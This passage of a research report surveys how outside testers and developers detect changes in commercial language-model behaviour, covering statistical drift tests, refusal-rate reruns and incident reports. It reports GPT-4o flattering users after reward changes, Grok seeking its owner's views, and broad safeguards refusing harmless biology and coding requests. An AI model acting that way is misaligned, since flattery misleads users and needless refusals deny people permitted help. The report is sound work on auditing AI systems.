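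In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a modified model about three times in four. The modifications included quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test could also detect training on code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles, which suggests that a tester doesn't need to guess the subject of an update. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model.

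Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that were serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the reference models themselves. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions, and 11 of the 31 did. One company's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

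Two endpoints can differ in their output distributions without one being worse. On programming problems, the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Some pairs were far apart because they gave different kinds of wrong answers.

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has reference weights for Claude or GPT, so customers have to use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference. They can't use tests that require a trusted copy of the model, such as the one in *DiFR* (2025), which checks where an endpoint's chosen tokens rank among a local model's predictions.

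The similarity score determines which changes the test can detect. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that an agent chooses, and two actions match only if the agent picked the same option in the same situation. A clinic could similarly count two answers as matching if both are refusals or neither is. The test would then detect changes in refusal but not in style.

### Tracking the probability of one token

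An answer reveals which token the model picked but not how close the others came. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the leading candidates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to monitor an endpoint with the shortest possible request:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply.
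2. The service returns that token along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely ones.
3. The tester repeats the request, because rounding and server load make the values fluctuate slightly.
4. For each token, a program averages the values from an earlier period and from a later one. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
5. Shuffling the samples between the periods shows how large a difference chance would produce.

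One token can be enough because retraining usually alters weights throughout a model, so even the reply to "x" shifts a little. In laboratory tests on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Across 290 modified models, it scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for repeated multiple-choice questions and 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. The intervals for the first two overlap, so the method's main advantage over multiple-choice questions is that it is cheaper. At GPT-4.1's rates, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with multiple-choice questions. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so a test has to combine samples from many hours.

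Because costs were low, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes were on models with public weights, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. If we treat the endpoints as independent, the rule of three makes this result compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

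These changes are only suspected, because nobody confirmed them, and some may be trivial. On one endpoint, for example, the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts text to tokens.

More seriously for anyone interested in refusals, the method could miss a change to a safety classifier. A classifier that reacts only to questions about pathogens would probably ignore the letter "x", so a developer could replace the classifier without affecting the monitor's results. Many services also don't return the log probabilities the method needs. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models, only 23% of 710 working endpoints returned them.

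### Watching prompts that are almost tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) that needs only the output tokens. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two possible next tokens have almost equal scores. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by $g$, and no other token is close, the model picks the first with probability

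$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

at temperature $T$. Suppose a small update moves $g$ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting that would take hundreds of thousands of runs. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few runs are enough. For a prompt with a clear favourite, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect, because the model picks the same token before and after the update.

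To find border inputs for B3IT, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. At temperature zero, the first token can vary because rounding breaks near-ties between tokens differently from run to run. The tester then runs each border input 50 times to record which tokens normally appear.

In the second stage, the tester reruns the border inputs at intervals. The simplest version of the method raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of samples but not the other. If an update makes the model always output the same one of two tied tokens, the test will almost certainly detect that the other has disappeared.

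The difficulty is that small samples can cause false alarms. When two tokens are equally likely, three new samples will all show the same one 25% of the time, even if nothing has changed. Eight samples reduce this to less than 1%, provided the tokens are exactly equally likely. For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used three samples for each of five prompts, averaged the differences, and counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days.

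Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry in which the provider Together AI reported redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint at the prices of these endpoints, most of which are inexpensive.

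In the laboratory, B3IT performed nearly as well as log-probability tracking and cost about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only output tokens. But the controls a service offers limit its use. The newest Claude models accept only a temperature of 1, at which border inputs lose their special sensitivity. Some services hide the start of a model's reasoning, so the tester never sees the first token. Deterministic serving would remove the ties that B3IT looks for, though a tester could then treat any change in the answer to a fixed prompt as evidence that the system had changed.

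### False alarms over time

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour for a year would give about 438 false alarms on a single unchanged endpoint. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give nearly nine.

The log-probability study avoided this with a very high threshold. Every hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. That should exclude most ordinary noise, but it could easily miss a gradual change. If a provider moved its traffic to a new version over ten days, each comparison of neighbouring days would contain only a fraction of the shift.

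Chauvin and colleagues mention an alternative they didn't try, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954. It adds up small excesses that wouldn't justify an alarm on their own. If $x_t$ is the number of refusals on day $t$, the running sum is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k),$$

where $k$ lies between the normal number and the number the tester wants to detect. The sum stays near zero while refusals are normal and climbs when they stay high.

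For example, suppose a clinic sends the same 100 legitimate dosing questions every day. The system normally refuses about five, and the clinic wants to know if that rises to ten. It sets $k$ at 7 and raises an alarm when the sum reaches 10. In these invented results, the provider changes a filter on the night before day 5.

| Day | Refusals | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 |
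| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 11 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming. Day 7 has no more refusals than day 2, when nothing had changed.

If the questions behave independently, this chart takes about four days on average to detect a rise from five refusals a day to ten, and gives a false alarm roughly once a decade. A rule that reacted to any single day with 14 or more refusals would be slower, taking about eight days, and would give false alarms more often, about once every six years. But the chart depends on an accurate baseline. If the true average were six refusals a day instead of five, it would give a false alarm about twice a year. The clinic should spend several weeks measuring the baseline before it relies on the chart.

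Li's betting method for monitoring judges limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise one and only controls how long that usually takes. For a clinic that can check an alarm in an afternoon, the chart's occasional false alarms are worth accepting because it finds real changes sooner.

### Four models retested after several weeks

Cheap monitors detect that something has changed, but showing whether refusals changed requires prompts that a system might refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) provides 542 biology prompts written by specialists. The researchers hold that models should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144, which are benign. In May 2026 they sent every prompt ten times to several leading models, and on 2 July they repeated the test on four of those models, using the same prompts and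 grading. These four models had the same names in both tests, unlike the three Claude releases in *RefusalBench*.

| Model | Correct refusals, May | Correct refusals, July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | about 0 |

Run-to-run noise can't explain the three large changes. Even if every prompt had a 50% chance of refusal, the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size would be only about 1.1 points. A change in the judges is unlikely to explain them either. Three commercial models labelled the written answers by majority vote, and one of them could have changed between the tests, but that would probably have moved all four results in the same direction. In fact, one rose, two fell and one held steady.

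The result for Claude is slightly less reassuring than it looks. Marshall and colleagues first tested it on 28 May, so it had only five weeks to change, compared with more than seven for the others.

The share of benign prompts answered changed by about 2 percentage points or less for all four models. Gemini therefore refused many more of the risky prompts without a matching rise in over-refusal. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that greater safety need not reduce usefulness. The averages support this, but 2 points is about three of the 144 benign prompts, and the set has only six on each subject. A laboratory that works on parasites could lose most of the answers it needs with little change in the overall share.

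GPT-5.5's under-refusal on this set rose from about 33% to 48%. Both percentages combine the most dangerous category with dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists, which accounts for 149 of the 398 prompts. They also compared the two tests theme by theme and found that the changes were spread broadly across the themes in both categories.

With only two dates, the researchers can't tell when each change happened or whether it lasted. A gradual shift, a sudden update in June and a temporary fault on 2 July would all look the same. Daily runs of a smaller set of prompts could distinguish these possibilities and would cost less than repeating all 542 prompts ten times.

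There is some evidence of similar changes in other kinds of behaviour. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Kaplan criticises this and other outside studies because none states the smallest change it could have detected.

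### One model, two interfaces

Most of these tests use the programming interface, while most people use a website or an app. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, compared the two by asking models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100, with two uncontroversial statements as controls. The ethnonationalist claim starts from accepted ideas about evolution and extends them to ethnic groups in a way that genetics doesn't support.

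In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating in all 15 runs on the website, but the same version gave a rating of 25 in all 20 runs through the API. This difference is too large to be chance. GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the API in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February, a decline that could easily be chance.

The study also found a change that a monitor on the programming interface would have missed. In late October and early November, Grok 4's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92. Within two weeks they had settled between 70 and 75, though xAI, its developer, had documented no change. The average rating through the programming interface was 24.8 in both periods.

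Scarso and colleagues set the temperature to zero in the programming interface but couldn't control it on the websites, so sampling may account for some of the extra scatter in the website results. But a temperature difference is unlikely to explain Claude's 15 refusals on the website, because the model never refused through the programming interface. A different system prompt or filter is a more likely explanation, though the researchers say they don't know the cause.

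Intermediaries can also affect results. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter after the ratings they got through it differed by up to 10 points from those they got directly from the developers. A hospital should therefore monitor through the same interface, intermediary and kind of account that its staff use.

### What an alarm leaves unexplained

Outside tests can sometimes narrow down which part of the alignment layer changed. In the BioTIER test in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all of its refusals itself. By July, nearly all refusals came as a refusal marker from the service around the model. This suggests a new or stricter filter, although Google could also have retrained the model at the same time. For GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, the reruns don't show whether the weights, the system prompt or a filter changed.

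If one monitor shows refusals of biology questions rising while another shows unchanged log probabilities for the prompt "x", a filter is a more likely cause than retraining. This inference is weaker when a service uses routing, since it may answer "x" with one model and send biology questions to another.

Outsiders also have to guess why a change happened. A rise in refusals could be a deliberate response to a new threat, a side effect of an update meant for something else, or a fault. When the log-probability researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

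Monitoring also can't show whether a change harmed anyone, because the tester sees only the answers to test prompts. BioTIER records whether an answer contains the substance of what the prompt asked for, but not whether the information is correct or would help someone cause harm. GPT-5.5's lower refusal rate therefore doesn't show that anyone obtained dangerous help. If a clinic's chart raises an alarm about dosing questions, the clinic still has to check its own records and ask its staff whether a patient's treatment was delayed.

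## Incident reports from developers

Unlike outside testers, developers know what they changed, when they changed it, and which tests the update passed. Some publish this history after a failure, and their reports explain how an update can pass testing and still make the product worse. However, each report comes from the company whose product failed, and few include data that others can check.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

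In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to post-training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and this update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from removing the changes one at a time, so the effect of the thumbs signal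 alone is unknown.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (tests on stored prompts), and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well.

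The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI looked at thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on all three. Testing with more users would have made the results more precise but no more informative. The experts' unease didn't depend on user approval, so it deserved more weight than such a vague concern normally would.

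The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users could have encountered at least three versions of GPT-4o: the old one, the new one, and the new one with an edited system prompt. A tester who ran the same prompts on Wednesday 23 April and Wednesday 30 April might have found no change.

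OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it committed to announcing small updates in the future.

### A habit that spread beyond its setting

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. No evaluation had failed, but users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words asked colleagues to include them in the resulting check. The increases didn't seem alarming, so OpenAI found the cause only after mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, about four months later.

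The cause of the goblin mentions was a reward for "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality's instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them during training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures even more often. The company had to instruct Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them.

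Mentions of goblins are harmless, but the same mechanism could affect refusals. A model trained to be more careful with questions about pathogens might also become more careful with questions about kitchen hygiene. Developers therefore need to test models in contexts that an update wasn't meant to affect.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, explains why many users thought the company's coding agent had become worse. None of the three causes was a safety update, but one of them is good evidence that a single line in a system prompt can affect the agent's output.

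On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had correctly shown slightly weaker performance and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged what users wanted. It restored the old default on 7 April after users said they preferred the better answers.

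On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it. It released a fix on 10 April.

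Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had 11 open when the report came out and estimated spending more time in them than in recent sessions. Tests that always start with a fresh session would miss the bug no matter how many times testers ran them.

Anthropic made the prompt change on 16 April, alongside Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. The new instruction was to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic ran further ablations with a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

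The drop is plausible, especially since it appeared in two models, but the figure is rough. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether 3% means percentage points. It also singled out one evaluation from a larger set, and choosing the test with a visible drop tends to overstate the effect. The company says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might be harmless in a different prompt.

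The earlier clean results are less surprising when we consider how large a test would have to be. Suppose the line lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points and changed the outcome on 10% of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in a paired comparison, Anthropic would have needed about

$$N = 0.10\times\left(\frac{2.8}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 870$$

tasks. A test with 100 tasks could reliably detect only a drop of about 9 points.

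Users noticed the problems first, but Anthropic found their early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, the third began six days after the second was fixed, and each affected a different share of the traffic. A serious fault can be hard to detect in total complaints if it affects only a small share of sessions. Suppose a bug affects 5% of sessions and doubles the number of complaints from them. If users normally make 1,000 complaints a week, the total rises to about 1,050, but chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 32. Counted separately, complaints from the affected sessions would rise from about 50 to 100, an increase of about seven standard deviations.

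Complaints also can't show what caused a decline. Users reported similar declines in Claude's answers in August 2025, although nobody had changed the alignment layer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes those declines to infrastructure bugs. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, and its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reports mitigations for every identified cause by 12 September.

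The 2026 problems didn't affect Anthropic's API, so outside monitors that used it would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue measuring the effect of individual lines. It will also have more of its staff use the same build as the public, and will gradually release changes that might make the model less capable.

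### Fable 5's visible and hidden safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to selected partners, but has additional safeguards. In Anthropic's apps, classifiers flagged some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). The apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user of the switch.

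Anthropic said at launch that it had accepted overly broad safeguards, which would sometimes catch harmless requests, so that it could release the model quickly. It promised to narrow them later. Its testing had focused on whether attackers could get past the safeguards. For example, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards and found none.

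The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though Anthropic didn't say how many of those were false alarms. The rate was much higher for biologists because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, as it acknowledged in August. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes early independent tests in which Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

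On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8, or 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average of the two, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, at least three times the average rate for sessions.

One of Fable 5's safeguards, which applied to requests about developing frontier LLMs, such as building the systems that train them, was hidden from users. The original system card, the document that describes a model's testing and safeguards, disclosed this in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a further excerpt that lists three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small number of weights.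 Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Testers would have struggled to detect the safeguard's effect. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have had only a 26% chance of including an affected one, and the answer to that request would have been somewhat worse but labelled with the correct model name. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers, and they might have blamed chance or a weak model.

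Critics learned of the safeguard from the system card, not from testing, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives, which let the company launch sooner. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The change made the safeguard easier to measure, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

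Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now describes the visible version. Its changelog records the replacement, but readers have to look elsewhere for most of the original wording. Testers should save the documentation on the day they run a test, because the developer may later change both the system and its description.

The safeguards have continued to change under the same model name. At the end of June, after researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The August biology update reduced false alarms. Both announcements quantify the improvement, but neither gives a figure for the type of error that might have worsened.

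The biology update also reached customers at different times. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, it reached Anthropic's own services on 6 August and was to reach Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry later. During the rollout, two hospitals using Fable 5 through different cloud providers could have received different answers to the same question.

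OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Classifiers send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that this can affect legitimate work. When rerouting began, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program displayed a notice about it, although request logs named the responding model. Some checks applied to whole accounts, so a tester who sent a batch of security prompts could have caused the account to be rerouted, and every later run would have measured GPT-5.2.

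### Grok and Gemini

xAI leaves the system prompts of its chatbot Grok open for anyone to read. In February 2025 users found a new line in them telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. As Fortune (2025) reported, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. The users didn't need to test any outputs, because they could read the change itself.

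Three months later, Grok began making false claims about violence against white South Africans in answers on a range of subjects. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to alter the chatbot. Grok appeared to work normally again the next day.

The failure in July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X, had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code had unexpectedly brought deprecated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Reading a published prompt can reveal a problem only if the live system uses no other instructions, so developers also need to record everything that reaches the model as instructions.

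Later that month xAI edited the system prompt of Grok 4, its newest model, to fix a problem that the prompt had not caused. When users asked for its opinion, the model sometimes inferred that it should agree with its maker and searched for Musk's posts, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). In the other three cases, xAI explained how the faulty instructions had got in but not which tests, if any, the altered system had passed.

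The evidence about Google's Gemini is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an app update in late August 2026 led Gemini to refuse harmless fiction and a question about file formats. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The complaints may well be accurate, but nobody can say whether a filter changed without confirmation from Google or results from the same prompts before and after the update.

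### Which signals the tests missed

The table covers the confirmed incidents for which the developer identified a specific change.

| Incident | What changed | Who noticed | Time to reversal or fix | Missed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Post-training | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | 4 days until the rollback began | Experts' unease, with no test for sycophancy |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Reward for one personality | Users and staff | About 4 months | A habit spreading to other settings |
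| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Users | 34 days | Users' preference for quality over speed |
| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | Handling of old reasoning | Users | 15 days | Behaviour in sessions resumed after an hour |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | System prompt | Users, then Anthropic's ablations | 4 days | A small loss outside the original test set |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden safeguard | Readers of the system card | About 2 days | Objections to secrecy, which no output test measures |
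| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Users who read the prompt | Not stated | A new line that review should have stopped |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied instructions | Users | 16 hours | Old instructions reaching the live system |

More runs of the existing tests would have helped with few of these failures. The length limit in Claude Code is the most likely exception, because a small test can miss a small drop in scores. Even there, Anthropic found the drop only after it broadened its set of evaluations. The other incidents required a different test, different test conditions or a different judgement about the results.

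### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

Published incidents alone don't show how often updates fail, because developers rarely publish the number of updates they made. OpenAI did for GPT-4o, reporting five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. If the April 2025 update was one of the five and the other four went well, the failure rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%. However, OpenAI disclosed the total only because one of the updates had failed, and it left out smaller changes.

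A failure becomes a published incident only if someone notices it, the developer traces it and the company decides to report it. If each step happened 90% of the time, the eight incidents in the table would represent about 11 failures. At 50% per step, they would represent 64. The reports don't show which is closer, and a company with more published incidents may simply be more open.

Incident reports probably understate under-refusal more than over-refusal. People complain when a chatbot refuses to help or loses the context of a task, but someone who gets dangerous instructions that the policy prohibits has no reason to report it.

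Problems that developers find before release usually don't become incidents. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and it addressed most of them by updating the Claude.ai system prompt. A clinic that builds its own product on the API writes its own system prompt, so it may not get those changes.

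To estimate a failure rate, outsiders would need a list of every update a developer made over a fixed period, including those that caused no incident, and results from the same test set before and after each update.

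## Release tests in medicine, finance and other high-stakes uses

A hospital or bank that builds a product on a commercial model has to do some of the testing itself, because the developer doesn't know which answers patients or customers depend on. Several recent studies offer a starting point by measuring how much answers vary between repeated runs on medical and financial tasks.

### Medical advice from repeated runs

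In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots the same 150 patient questions about respiratory health in early July 2026 and repeated the questions about ten days later. Two respiratory physicians graded the 900 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. In the table, "emergencies" are the 50 questions for which the right advice was to get emergency care at once.

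| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers, first round | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors, first round | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies rated as less urgent than they were | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Questions with consistent answers in both rounds | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

Between 6% and 15% of questions got inconsistent answers. Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, where they couldn't see the exact version, the routing or the safety settings, so they don't attribute the differences to chance alone. Asking each question twice within each round would have given them a baseline for how much answers vary within the same version.

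A smaller study, *Large language models for late-life depression*, compared 30 pairs of answers from each of three chatbots. Major disagreements about urgency occurred in one pair for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and four for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The 95% intervals for ChatGPT (about 0.1% to 17%) and Doubao (about 4% to 31%) overlap, and the study is too small to rank the chatbots on this measure.

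Average scores can hide changes on individual questions. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two sets of clinical questions, in two modes. Each average varied by no more than about a point between runs, but 8% to 20% of questions received different scores in any two runs.

Release tests also have to check correctness, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that works through a clinical guideline step by step. Across ten runs of the same 50 scenarios, it gave the right urgency every time for 47. A variant that read the guideline as a whole was almost as consistent, but it was right every time for only 43 and wrong every time for one. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles for 77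 of 200 medical exam questions.

Comparisons between versions are rarer. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patient questions three times each to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, through both ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, 76% of ChatGPT's answers asked the patient for more information, compared with 54% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. A hospital that had tested only GPT-5.3 would have wrongly expected ChatGPT to ask more often than the API with GPT-5.4 too. The change of version may not have caused the reversal, because GPT-5.4 had extended reasoning and web search switched on and GPT-5.3 had neither.

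The clinical content differed less between interfaces. Two GPT-5.3 answers from the same interface shared about 65% of the clinical concepts they introduced, and two from different interfaces shared about 62%. Without the same-interface baseline, the 62% overlap would make the interfaces look very different.

*Evaluation of large language models in percutaneous coronary intervention decision-making* reports correlations of 0.86 and 0.96 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two groups of tasks about treating narrowed heart arteries. Even with correlations this high, the recommended treatment could have changed for individual patients.

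### Medical orders that change or disappear

An agent that can order tests and drugs may act differently on each run while its score stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Same Patient, Different Order* using MedAgentBench, a benchmark built around a simulated hospital record system. They tested two small open models at two temperatures, running each of 50 tasks five times per model and temperature, for 1,000 runs in all.

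At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in at least one of five runs on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of these tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others, and on 28 it changed a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. The benchmark failed all five runs on 22 of the 43 tasks, so its score did not reflect these differences.

Lowering the temperature to 0.05 made the model more consistent. It then placed orders in 21 tasks, and in 20 of them it did so on every run. These rates don't apply to leading models, since both models tested were compressed versions that passed only 18% to 31% of their runs.

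The benchmark also returns a success message to the agent for any order in a readable format, without sending the order to the record server. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tried the agents' requests on the real server software, it rejected those sent to one of the addresses the agents had used. A hospital testing an agent should therefore compare the orders themselves, in an environment that returns the same errors as a live system.

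### Repeatability in finance

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured how often repeated runs gave identical text on three tasks: answering questions from company filings, summarising information for clients, and turning questions into database queries. They tested five models with 16 runs per condition, 480 in all. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B always gave identical outputs, while GPT-OSS-120B did so 12.5% of the time (95% interval: 3.5% to 36%). At a temperature of 0.2, the database queries stayed stable, but only 25% to 75% of the answers from filings were identical.

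Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work and that the largest model they tested doesn't comply. Their comparison of five models can't establish an effect of size, because the models also differed in design and serving software. In Larsen's experiment, by contrast, a Qwen 2.5 model the same size as one they tested gave identical text for only 18% of prompts at temperature zero. Sixteen identical runs are also compatible with a true rate of differing outputs of up to 17%.

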